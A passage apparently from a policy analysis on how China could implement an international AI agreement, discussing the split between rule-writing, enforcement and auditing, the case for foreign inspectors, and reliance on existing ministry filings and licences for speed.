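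Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish writing rules, enforcing them and checking compliance, and compare the three to tax law, tax withholding from wages and audits. A Chinese office that did all three would be auditing itself. The government might accept that for a domestic rule, as it does in other areas. Foreign states probably would not, and would want their own inspectors or those of an international body, however China assigned the other two tasks.

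Relying on existing departments would also be faster. The Export Control Law took more than three years to pass after its first public draft. A State Council regulation can be quicker, and ministries can issue an announcement within weeks, but only where a higher rule already gives them the power. An agreement that had to take effect within months would therefore rely on the energy review, the telecoms licence, the CAC's filing and MOFCOM's export registration. Oversight of the training run itself would depend on what the developer chose to report.
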